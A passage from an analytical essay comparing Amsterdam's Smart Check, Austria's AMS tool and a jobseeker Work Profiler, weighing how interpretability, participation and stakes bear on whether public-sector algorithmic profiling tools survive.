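This looks like good evidence for Räz's proposal, since jobseekers contribute to the assessment and can discuss the reasons for it. But the tool may also have lasted because jobseekers have less to fear from an unnecessary interview than benefit applicants have from an investigation. And jobseekers who are left to use online services may never find out that a model was involved, in which case the fact that they don't object doesn't show that they accept it.

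### What three cases can't settle

| | Smart Check | AMS tool | Work Profiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Yes, it shows one curve per variable | Yes, it has one weight per characteristic | Counsellors see the main risk factors |
| Who had a say? | A council of recipients and advocates, on the design | Jobseekers, who could have had a disagreement recorded | Jobseekers, through their answers and in conversation |
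| Who could stop it? | The alderman and the city council | The regulator and the courts | The service itself, though individuals can skip the questions |
| What was at stake? | An investigation | Access to paid support | An early interview |
| Outcome | Pilot in 2023, abandoned in 2024 | Blocked in 2020, cleared in 2025, not revived | In national use since 2015 |

*The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025), an article in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, offers a framework for analysing how such tools gain legitimacy, meet opposition and lead to compromise. Both failed tools involved compromises of a kind. Amsterdam dropped year of birth from its tool, and the AMS let jobseekers put their disagreement on file. Neither dealt with the main objection, which in Amsterdam was that the tool should not exist and in Austria was that no law permitted it.

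The three tools in the table differ in almost every respect, including the organisation, the year and how closely journalists were watching, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. The results could mean that participation works in the use of a tool but not in its design, or that the stakes matter more than either kind of participation. The second explanation is more plausible because it fits what jobseekers said in the Berlin workshop and what surveys have found about punitive uses of AI.

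Rotterdam also had to suspend its welfare fraud model, which the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports it had never tested for disproportionately flagging vulnerable groups. This suggests that Smart Check wasn't stopped because of its openness. But unlike the two readable models, the black-box models in Flanders and Sweden have not been stopped.

The record also over-represents disputed systems. Amsterdam and Austria are well documented because people fought over their tools, which led to court judgments, public evaluations and a long journalistic investigation. Any agency that avoided a fight by consulting its clients early would have left far less to study.
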